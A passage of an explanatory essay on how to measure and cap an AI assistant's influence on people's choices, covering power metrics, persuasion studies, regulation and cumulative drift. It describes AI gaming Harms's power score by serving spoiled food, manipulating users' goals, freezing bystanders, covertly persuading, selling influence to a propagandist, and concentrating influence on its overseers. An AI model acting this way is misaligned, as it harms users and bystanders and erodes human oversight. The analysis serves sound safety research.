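If the servants always bring what she orders, the first figure rises to 70 and her power to nearly 57. If they instead ignore her orders, read her face and always bring her favourite, she eats pizza every day, but her power is zero. Harms gets this result by changing only the order between the two terms of the subtraction. In both terms, the servants see a face that shows random values. Because the order has no effect on what arrives, the terms cancel.

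A reader asked why an AI would not manipulate Alice into ordering whatever is easiest to supply. Harms answered with the case of an AI that makes her order pizza whatever her values are. Her order is then the same in both terms of the measure, so her power is again zero. This is an advantage over counting options or measuring empowerment, because under those measures Alice could still say "cake". Maya would also have no power under Harms's measure if an assistant got her to accept regardless of what she valued.

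But the subtraction has a serious flaw, which Harms published the following year. A capable AI can raise the score by lowering the second term instead of raising the first. The order and the face always express the same values in the second term, because one random set of values produces both, but they almost never do in the first, so the AI can tell which term it is in. It scores best if it obeys when the order and face disagree and does something dreadful when they agree.

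Suppose Alice's orders always reveal her values exactly, and the kitchen also holds spoiled food, which she and almost every other possible queen would value at −100. Obedient servants give her a power of 80 − 13.3, or about 67. Servants who bring spoiled food whenever the order matches the face give her 80 − (−100) = 180. The real Alice's orders do match her face, so she eats spoiled food every day, even though her score is much higher than it would be with obedient servants.

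Harms considered dropping the subtracted term. The formula would then reward the AI for acting on the most typical values whenever a person's instructions were unclear, and if gathering power on her behalf would serve most values, the AI might do so until she clarified. He concluded that the formula was best kept as a cautionary tale, and pointed out that none of the researchers who had read it had spotted the error. The flaw in the formula does not refute the underlying idea that power lies in the connection between what a person values and what her actions bring about. But it does suggest that having an AI maximise such a measure is much riskier than having people check it afterwards.

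### When the goals themselves change

To compare the measures, suppose that Maya is equally likely to want each of the four futures, and that the one she wants is worth 100 to her and the others nothing. At the start, she always gets the one she wants. In the first change, the assistant lets the deadlines for college and remote work pass, and she stays in her present job if she wanted either of those. In the second, it gets her to accept the offer whatever she wants. In the third, it makes her want the offer, and she accepts.

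| Measure | At the start | Two options closed | Accepts whatever she wants | Made to want the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Value of the menu | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Entropy of her choices (bits) | 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of reachability | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Goal-based power (bits) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Goal revelation (bits) | 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 2 |
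| Harms's power | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75 |

All eight measures detect the closing of Maya's options, and four detect an assistant overriding what she wants. Only the entropy of her choices detects the change in her goals, and it would fall just as far if she had come to want the offer on her own after a month's thought.

The three measures in the bottom rows fail in the last column because of how their designers treat goals. Heitzig and Potham sum over goals that a person might have, so the system need not know or guess which one she has. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues fix the probabilities of the goals before the interaction starts. Harms draws values from a fixed distribution that favours simple ones. He explains that if he used the person's actual values, the AI could change her score by changing which values she was likely to have. Making her values certain would bring the score to zero, and making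 them more random would usually increase it, so the AI would have a reason to scramble them.

Measures of power seem to face a dilemma over how to treat a person's goals. If the measure depends on her actual goals, an assistant that maximises it can gain by changing them. If the measure holds her goals fixed, changing them doesn't lower the assistant's score, so it will change them whenever that helps with something else. Harms added the similarity term because he saw that an AI maximising his measure would otherwise reshape a person's values entirely if this gave her more power. Heitzig and Potham sketch a compromise, in which the system gradually learns what a person wants and gives those goals more weight. But if moving were easy and staying hard, such a system could raise its score by making Maya want to move.

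A limit based on power therefore needs a separate limit on changes in what the person wants, and that second limit has its own problems with baselines. Even alone, the power limit would rule out a good deal, including missed deadlines, ignored instructions and lies that keep people from getting what they want.

### Bystanders

People can also lose power to an assistant that never speaks to them. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work. They tested how often such losses occur in a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards a goal, which reappeared elsewhere when they reached it. The assistants learned by trial and error to help the user, some by maximising the user's effective empowerment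 and others by inferring and serving the user's goal.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four types of assistant. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment over the next three steps with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than random actions would have.

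| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers and serves the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The rates run from 27% to 96%, with the highest occurring when the assistant can freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-serving assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The assistant that maximises empowerment estimates the user's prospects by assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it has already allowed for the interference and gains less by stopping it. If this is right, more capable assistants need not harm bystanders more, but the harm depends greatly on what the assistants are trying to achieve.

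The paper counts any drop in the bystander's empowerment as disempowerment, however small, so the percentages do not measure how much bystanders typically lost. The percentages also depend on the random baseline. In some layouts the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box, so leaving it there counts as disempowerment. Against a baseline of inaction, it would not. The bystanders were also simple route-planning programs that never adapted, whereas people who kept losing options would presumably object.

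Yang and colleagues tried to remedy this by rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this objective in 110 further layouts, in 106 of which the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals.

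An equal sum lets a large gain for one person make up for a large loss to another. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that limits such trades:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I), summed over people

The larger ξ is, the more the total depends on whoever has the least. With ξ = 2, if one person drops from 1 bit to zero, no gain for three others who began with 1 bit each can make up for it. This would protect a bystander's last remaining choice quite firmly. The assistant would also have to know what every bystander could do, and Yang and colleagues doubt that this is realistic when there are many bystanders, even for a plain sum.

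## Setting a tolerance

Whichever measure a designer adopts, someone has to decide how much influence is too much. They also have to choose whether to set the limit as a cap, a penalty or a budget, because the same number can permit very different conduct in each.

### Caps, penalties and budgets

A *hard cap* rules out every policy whose influence exceeds the tolerance ε. If the measure is KL divergence, the rule is D(P ‖ Q) ≤ ε, where P is again Maya's choice distribution with the assistant and Q is her distribution under the baseline. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the same inequality to describe how far a commercial AI's recommendations can depart from their default, given how the vendor trained it. Park works out how large this "deviation budget" must be before the system can reverse a recommendation. The formula applies equally to people. If someone would choose an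 option with probability q, bringing them to even odds takes a divergence of

D(½ ‖ q) = −½ log₂ [ 4q(1 − q) ]

Bringing someone to 50% takes 0.74 bits if they start at 90% and 2.33 bits if they start at 99%. With a cap of 0.029 bits, the size of a move from 50% to 60%, an assistant could change which option someone is more likely to choose only if they started between about 40% and 60%. People with firm intentions would keep them, at least within a single decision. But the cap protects mistaken intentions too. If Maya were 90% likely to accept and the assistant discovered that the employer was nearly bankrupt, it could lower that only to 83.5%. Park notes a similar problem for vendors, who can't tighten the budget to prevent harmful recommendations without also losing legitimate ones.

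With a *penalty*, the assistant maximises the benefit it expects minus λ times the divergence, where λ is the penalty per bit. Suppose it judges that accepting would be better for Maya than declining by an amount Δ. If it can bring about any distribution, the best one shifts her log-odds of accepting by Δ/λ bits. If λ is set so that a modest advantage justifies moving her from 50% to 60%, an advantage ten times as large would justify moving her to 98%. A cap of 0.029 bits would stop the assistant at 60% in both cases.

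The penalty seems better if the assistant is a good judge of benefits, since it allows a forceful warning when a life is at stake. But an assistant that overrates the job, or earns a commission from the employer, will also find large shifts worth the penalty. A cap limits the shift even when the assistant is wrong about what is good for Maya.

Either kind of limit can apply to each decision or to a total. With a cap of 0.029 bits per decision, the assistant could move Maya from 50% to 60% on each of ten decisions. With a total budget of 0.29 bits, it could do the same, or move her from 50% to 81% on one decision and leave the other nine alone. A budget lets the assistant save its influence for important decisions, but if it uses the whole budget on restaurants, it will have none left when the recruiter's letter arrives. A cap per decision avoids this but doesn't limit the total. It also requires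 someone to define what counts as one decision. Taking the job could be a single choice or a series that starts with whether to visit the city.

### What persuasion experiments have measured

Experiments in which an AI tries to change people's minds give a rough scale for the tolerance. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 and ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among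 people who had disagreed at the start. In those conditions the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

Opinions of presidential candidates moved less. In a *Nature* study by Hause Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the candidate it argued for rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland, voters' ratings of the candidates shifted by ten points on average, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion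 Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models outperform standard campaign advertisements, some by more than others.

These studies measure opinions, and a tolerance for shifts in opinion may be a poor guide to shifts in action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. People who had talked with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. In a second experiment with new instructions for the AI, the difference was 19.7 points. Across versions of the AI, there was no significant correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing. Arguments with a lot of information about the issue were among the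 best of eight strategies at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures, although they still raised signing by 16.2 points.

The effect of one conversation also differs greatly from that of a chatbot in daily use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 American voters used a chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some users' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of this shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point relative to people with the unmodified chatbot (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). At the end, some users of the unmodified chatbot had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted support by 21 points relative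 to a chat about autumn.

One reason for the gap is that basic income never came up for 40% of the people with the covert version. When it did come up, people moved less than those who had the open conversation. The covert instruction would therefore stay within a cap of ten points on the average user's shift, while a chatbot that held the open conversation with everyone would exceed it. But an average can hide a larger shift among users who raise the subject, so the designer has to say whether the cap applies to them or to the average user.

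Most of these figures are points on a rating scale, which don't convert exactly into choice probabilities. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes closer to a choice distribution. Its participants picked one of five books, so a random pick would be the sponsored one 20% of the time. Across five conditions, the share who picked the sponsored book ranged from 22.4% to 61.2%, a KL divergence from a random pick of 0.003 to 0.58 bits. A cap of 0.029 bits would allow a rise from 20% to 28.4%. It would permit the two conditions at 22.4% and 26.8% and prohibit the other three, which were at 40.7% and above.

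### Human advisers as a source for the number

A tolerance equal to a human adviser's influence is appealing because people already live with that much. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for it. In the study, AI systems and several groups of people tried to change strangers' opinions on political questions by text, and the results were compared with those of a neutral chat. The groups included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and received about eight hours' pay to research them. The last column of the table roughly converts each shift to bits by treating it as a change in probability from 50%.

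| Who did the persuading | Shift in agreement (points) | The same shift from 50% (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 0.006 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 0.014 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 0.015 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 0.020 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 0.027 |
| AI | about 13 | 0.049 |

Every group of people would stay under a cap of 0.029 bits, and the AI would exceed it. This alone doesn't make the cap a good choice, because the human standard varies more than fourfold in bits depending on which humans one picks, and it also varies with the task. When the aim was to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised them by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was therefore more than three times the human effect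 for donations, but less than twice the human effect for opinions.

A more basic problem is that these people were trying to persuade rather than advise. A doctor who reads out a test result may move a patient from 5% to 95% in favour of an operation, and nobody thinks she has influenced the patient too much. The size of the effect depends on the result. "As much as a human adviser" is therefore a different number for each piece of news, and the designer would have to estimate it each time.

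The same study tested a cap that a company could impose without knowing anything about Maya's choice distribution. The researchers made the AI write at a human pace, with messages of about 55 words and a wait of about 92 seconds before each. Its usual messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately. The restriction reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, which made it about as persuasive as the coached debaters. But the restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and people said they learned less from it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so the restriction probably works by removing both facts and falsehoods.

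### Consent and the propagandist

Maya could also set the number herself. The commenter on Harms's proposal who wanted an AI to have only the influence typical of its instructions also suggested that the AI track how much influence it was supposed to have in each context. An instruction would then carry an *influence budget*, and the AI would ask Maya if it was unsure how much influence she wanted.

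Harms found the idea promising but raised an objection. Suppose a propagandist gives resources to any AI that brainwashes its users into holding certain values. An AI told to teach philosophy within a budget for influence could use that budget to promote the propagandist's values in exchange for resources. In Maya's case, she might allow the lessons to shift her by up to ten points, when good lessons would shift her by only four. The assistant could give her those lessons and, in exchange for resources from the employer, use the other six points to influence her in the employer's favor, by choosing examples that make people who stay near their parents look timid. The total would remain within what she allowed, but more than half of it would be influence she never agreed to.

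Harms suggested that the AI should carry out the instruction in a more "central" way, roughly as people would expect. This would probably stop the trade, but the AI would have to know which effects belong to teaching philosophy. Once it knows that, the size of the budget matters much less. A designer could instead forbid the AI to accept payment for influence. That would address the employer's case, but it would not stop an assistant with aims of its own from spending the spare six points on them.

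Consent explains why some large influences are acceptable. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) that many people want persuasion from services such as weight management and educational coaching. A general cap would make those services useless. However, people who sign up approve a purpose or a method, and few could say how many points of influence they would allow. If a company let users set the number, many would keep the default, as many employees did with their retirement plans. The assistant might also talk Maya into raising her budget, so influence on the budget itself would need a separate rule.

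### Legal and company thresholds

European law sets a qualitative threshold. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must cause someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The prohibition has applied since February 2025. European Commission guidelines issued that month exclude lawful persuasion from the prohibition and set no percentage.

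"Appreciably" describes how much a person's ability to decide is damaged, not how much their choice changes, so it doesn't set a tolerance for the change. A truthful warning that moves Maya by 40 points doesn't impair her ability to decide, while a lie that moves her by only two might count if the harm were serious enough.

The requirement that the person would not otherwise have taken the decision also gives different results from any of the distances. Suppose a deceptive assistant raises people's probability of accepting an offer from 50% to 60% and puts nobody off. Of every 60 people who accept, 50 would have done so anyway, so each can show only a one-in-six chance that the deception made the difference. If a court required this to be more likely than not, the deception would have to more than double the probability. That is impossible when the probability starts at 50%, but when it starts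 at 0.1%, a rise to just over 0.2% is enough. A test of individual causation therefore allows much larger shifts in evenly balanced choices than in rare ones. A regulator could avoid this problem by looking at the effect on a group, which the Act also covers.

AI companies have set thresholds too, mostly for what a model can do. The first, beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion and graded the risk from "low" to "critical". Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), no longer tracks persuasion. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company handles persuasion through other measures, including its specification of how its models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

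Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the changes as a whole. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, singled out the removal of persuasion as the big change it would not accept. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

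OpenAI's approach has some merit, because a ban on campaigning restricts influence by subject, without requiring anyone to measure how far votes have moved. But the ban does not apply to a chatbot that persuades people without a campaigner's instruction, and a company that no longer tracks its models' ability to persuade may be slow to notice that it has grown.

Google, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework in September 2025, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. The category covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind (2026) calls this capability level exploratory and describes experiments that compare people steered by an AI with a baseline group that has no AI. The level remains in version 3.1 of Google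 DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026.

The definition does not specify how much change is substantial. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on AI risk, criticises the framework as a whole for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. With a vague threshold, the company doesn't have to defend an arbitrary number, but outsiders can't tell when a model has crossed it.

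### What a cap lets through

Suppose a regulator ignores all this and picks the cap of 0.029 bits. This cap allows an assistant to move the probability of a choice from 50% to 60%, but also from 0.1% to about 1.25%, which makes a rare choice more than twelve times as common. If 100,000 people talked to such an assistant about their savings, 1,250 might give their savings to a stranger instead of 100.

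This result depends heavily on the measure. Each cap in the table lets the assistant raise a probability from 50% to at most 60%. The cells show the highest probability each cap allows from other starting points.

| Baseline probability | Total variation up to 0.10 | KL divergence up to 0.029 bits | Log-odds shift up to 0.58 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 20% | 16.5% | 14.3% |
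| 1% | 11% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 1.25% | 0.15% |

A cap that is strict about talking people into rare disasters is equally strict about talking them out of likely ones, unless the designer distinguishes the two cases by some other means. The log-odds cap looks safest because it lets a one-in-a-thousand choice rise only to about 1.5 in a thousand. But suppose a man is 99% likely to send his savings to a fraudster. Under the log-odds cap, the assistant may raise his chance of keeping them from 1% to only about 1.5%. Under the total variation cap, it may raise that chance to 11%, which still leaves him 89% likely to lose them.

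A capable AI could also choose where to use its allowance. Suppose it advises one member of a nine-person committee and raises her probability of voting yes from 50% to 60%. This raises the chance of a yes decision by ten percentage points if the other eight members are split four to four, but has no effect on the decision if they all agree. The shift in her vote is 0.029 bits in both cases. An AI that knows how the others will vote can reserve its influence for evenly split committees, and one that knows people well can find the evening when Maya is most open to a suggestion. The same tolerance therefore permits more as AI systems become more capable, so a limit that was reasonable for one model may be too high for its successor.

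A cap on the average divergence also lets an AI concentrate its influence on a few people. With a limit of 0.029 bits averaged over 1,000 evenly undecided users, an AI could fully determine the choices of 29 of them if it did not influence the rest. This would suit an AI that wanted to control particular people, such as the staff who oversee it.

### Whether anyone could check

To enforce a tolerance, an auditor would have to compare groups of people. Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

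n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ q(1 − q) + p(1 − p) ] / (p − q)²

where q is the baseline probability and p is the probability with the assistant. For a shift of one percentage point at 50%, this comes to about 39,000 people per group. Two groups make 78,000, slightly more than all the participants in the *Science* study. A shift of ten points takes only about 380 per group. To detect that a one-in-a-thousand choice has doubled takes around 23,500, even though the doubling may matter more than either.

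KL divergence measures how much evidence each choice provides, so an auditor can use it to work out how many people a test needs. Near even odds, the number of people per group multiplied by the divergence in bits must be about 11 to detect a shift. With 1,000 people per group, the tightest tolerance an auditor can enforce is therefore 0.011 bits, or a shift of about six percentage points from 50%.

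In the experiment on covert persuasion, Velez and colleagues had 2,566 respondents and could not distinguish a one-point change in support for the payment from zero. Judging by their margin of error, they would have needed about 37,000 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting such a change. They did detect a tiny effect on a finer scale that combined three questions. Better questions can therefore reduce the number of respondents needed, but only if the finer scale measures something that matters for the choice.

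Testing the AI without people would be much cheaper. Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute argues against relying on such tests in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about her team's trials with nearly 100,000 participants. Automated tests can show that a model produces persuasive arguments, she says, but the effect of an argument depends on the user, the length of the interaction and the context. Velez and colleagues suggest a more limited use for cheap tests. Covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot says, so outsiders could regularly send it the same prompts and look for changes in its answers. This might reveal that a company had altered the chatbot's instructions, though it would not measure the influence in points or bits.

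### Whether an arbitrary number matters

Any exact tolerance would be arbitrary to some degree. Nobody could show that 0.03 bits is right and 0.02 is wrong. At even odds, the first allows a shift of 10.2 percentage points and the second allows 8.3. Speed limits are also arbitrary, but they work because drivers know the limit, police can measure speed, and danger rises with speed. People can know an influence tolerance too, but they can measure whether an AI exceeds it only for large groups and fairly large shifts. It is also doubtful that harm rises with the size of the shift, since a large shift from an honest warning may do good and a small one from a lie may do harm.

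The exact value of ε seems to matter less than the measure it applies to, so a regulator should put more effort into choosing the measure than into negotiating ε. The three caps in the table allow the same probability when the baseline is 50%, but when the baseline is 0.1%, the loosest allows a probability nearly seventy times as high as the strictest does.

The consequence of crossing the limit also matters. If a company treats the tolerance as permission, a system it trains to sell will tend to use all of it, and every extra hundredth of a bit will mean more sales. If crossing the limit only requires someone to read the conversations and find out why people changed their minds, a badly chosen number wastes reviewers' time or lets some cases through. In the sponsored-book experiment, a limit of 0.029 bits would have sent reviewers to the three conditions in which at least 40% of people picked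 the sponsored book. They could then have checked whether the AI had recommended it honestly.

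## Whether small influences on one person add up over time

Maya has 100 conversations with the assistant before she decides about the job. Each one raises her log-odds of accepting by 0.04 in natural logarithms, or 0.058 bits on the scale used earlier. The first conversation raises her probability of accepting from 50% to 51%, and after the last it is 98%. She would hardly notice a one-point change, and an auditor would need tens of thousands of users to detect it.

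| Conversations so far | Probability of accepting | Steps added up, rolling baseline (bits) | Distance from the start, fixed baseline (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| 50 | 88% | 0.011 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.014 | 0.87 |

Both columns on the right use KL divergence, but by the end they differ by a factor of more than sixty. The divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift, so splitting a large shift into many small ones shrinks the sum of their divergences. With half-sized steps over 200 conversations, the sum would be only 0.007 bits. At the original step size, it would stay below 0.015 bits however many conversations took place. A limit of 0.029 bits on this sum would therefore never stop the assistant, while the same limit on divergence from the fixed baseline would stop it after ten conversations.

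Adding up total variation or log-odds would reveal the drift, since those steps sum to 48 percentage points or to 4 in log-odds. But these sums also count changes that cancel out. If the assistant raised Maya's probability by a point one day and lowered it by a point the next, and kept alternating, the total would reach 48 points in seven weeks, but her probability would still be about 50%.

A fixed baseline detects the drift, but it also counts changes that the assistant did not cause, such as Maya falling in love with someone in the new city. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that such changes are normal. People's preferences shift as they age, when they are hungry or short of money, and as a choice gets closer. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. Even measurement has an effect,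 because people express different preferences when they choose between options than when they rate or price them. Asking Maya every week how she feels about the job could itself change how she feels.

A designer could compromise by resetting the baseline once a year. With a cap of 0.029 bits, the assistant could then move her from 50% to 60% in the first year and to about 97% by the end of the sixth.

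### When pushes accumulate

In the example, Maya keeps the full effect of every conversation. Usually some of it fades. Let λ be the share of the accumulated shift that survives from one push to the next, and ε the size of each push. The shift after the next push is then

new shift = λ × old shift + ε

and it levels off at ε/(1 − λ). With one point per week and λ = 0.9, the ceiling is ten points, because at that level a tenth of the shift, one point, fades each week and the new push only replaces it. Maya would be halfway there after seven weeks. With λ = 1 nothing fades and the formula has no ceiling.

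The ceiling depends heavily on λ. This table uses the log-odds pushes of 0.04 from the opening example.

| Share surviving to the next push | Where Maya ends up, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 98% |
| 1 | ever closer to 100% |

The frequency of the pushes matters for the same reason. If 80% of an effect remains after a week, the total effect of weekly pushes levels off at five times that of a single push. With daily pushes of the same size, it levels off at about 32 times, because about 97% remains from one day to the next. A cap per conversation therefore permits much more influence on someone who talks to the assistant every day than on someone who talks to it once a week.

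The pushes also have to favour one option more often than the other. If each is equally likely to favour moving or staying, and nothing fades, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of pushes. After 100 pushes, Maya's chance of moving would typically be near 40% or 60%. But with a slight slant, such as 60 of the 100 pushes favouring moving, the surplus of 20 takes her to 69%. The effect of a slant grows in proportion to the number of pushes, so it eventually outweighs the random variation.

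An argument should have less effect when it is repeated. A rational person who hears the same argument about career prospects twice has no reason to shift their view again, and would reach 98% only if the conversations kept supplying new evidence. An assistant with many true but one-sided facts could keep supplying it for quite a while.

Near a tipping point, one small push can grow into a large shift. Suppose that people who lean towards moving join forums about the new city, which make them lean further, while people who lean towards staying spend more time with old friends. If this multiplies Maya's distance from 50% by 1.2 each week (λ is greater than 1 in the formula), a single one-point push takes her from 50% to about 88% in 20 weeks, without further influence from the assistant. A small push can also have a lasting effect when a decision is irreversible. If the assistant moves 100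 undecided people by one point on the day they decide whether to sign a contract, one extra person signs on average, and that person remains committed even after the others' opinions drift back.

### How long one conversation's effect lasts

Follow-up surveys give rough estimates of λ. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people talk to GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model responded with evidence tailored to each person. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

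*Science*, which published the paper, has since issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening of participants did not match the paper's description and that a coding error had added spliced rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, which cover 2,044 people and give the same result. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

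Effects in other studies have faded more. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed some participants again after a month in their *Science* study of political persuasion, and waited five to ten months in their contest between AI and expert human persuaders. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, then asked them about it again three weeks later. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) used conversations meant to make people more aware that they might be wrong, and followed up after two weeks.

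| What changed | Source | At once | At follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | *General Intellectual Humility* | 0.187 scale points | 0.187 after two weeks | all |
| Views of social media | Velez and colleagues | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 after three weeks | 60% |
| Political opinions | Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science* study | up to about ten points | after one month | 36–42% |
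| Political opinions, AI persuader | Hackenburg and colleagues, expert study | 12.9 points | 1.9 after five to ten months | 14% |
| Political opinions, human persuaders | Hackenburg and colleagues, expert study | 7.3 points | 0.4, not detectable | 5% |

The humility effect appears to have persisted in full, but the margin of error is wide enough to allow for a loss of almost half of it. In the same expert study, people made a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

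In one small experiment, a chatbot's measured effect on people's moral judgments grew only slightly on its own over two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used an index of how far those judgments had moved in the chatbot's intended direction. The index rose from 0.087 just after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later, but it also rose for a neutral chatbot, from −0.020 to 0.030. The gap between the two therefore grew only from 0.107 to 0.128, and the later comparison rests on about 45 people.

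A loss of roughly 60% in a month corresponds to a weekly λ of about 0.8. If the effect kept fading at that rate, almost none of it would remain after ten months, yet about a seventh of the AI's effect remained in the expert study. The comparison is loose because the topics and models differed, but it suggests that part of an effect fades quickly and part fades slowly or not at all.

Even a small permanent share of each push would let the total shift keep growing without limit. If a seventh of each push lasts forever, weekly pushes of one point add about seven points a year, on top of a temporary shift of three or four points. Given the study's margin of error, the lasting part could be from about 2 to 13 points a year. These figures also assume that what remained after ten months never fades and that the fiftieth push works as well as the first, though nobody has shown either.

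Effects can also fade because someone argues back. In experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026) found that an AI could raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory, but that later corrections reversed the increase. A person who hears from several sources is therefore harder to persuade gradually than one who hears from a single assistant.

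### What happens over many conversations

A direct test of accumulation would try to influence the same people repeatedly. The eight-week experiment on covert persuasion by Velez and colleagues comes closest. In addition to the final survey, they asked all participants about universal basic income in seven weekly surveys. There was no detectable effect in any of the weekly surveys, and the estimates, which ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, did not clearly grow. In the final survey, the three-question scale detected a tiny effect of 0.034 standard deviations.

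This is good evidence that a chatbot with such instructions would change little in two months of ordinary use, but weaker evidence about whether repeated attempts to persuade add up, because there were few of them. People with the covert version had an average of 3.0 conversations in which it argued for basic income, or 1.8 in which it argued against. After five weeks, only a third had had any such conversation. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which nearly doubled that share. An assistant that argued its case every day might produce a different result, but people would also be more likely to notice.

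*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help estimate how the effects of repeated conversations combine. Once a week for four weeks, 770 Italian adults discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same model. After each conversation, they reported how much their opinion had changed and how firmly they held it. However, the study had no comparison group that didn't talk to a model. The people who finished, out of 2,644 who registered, may also have been unusually open to such conversations.

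Repeated use could also make each later push stronger or more frequent. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first month, before any covert persuasion about basic income began. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, found that people in every experimental group felt closer to a chatbot over successive sessions and thought it more competent and useful. They also told it more about themselves, which could help it find arguments that work on them. The study does not establish that feeling closer caused people to disclose more.

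People's choice of adviser can also shift. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned a partner. After a five-minute chat, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had initially wanted a human.

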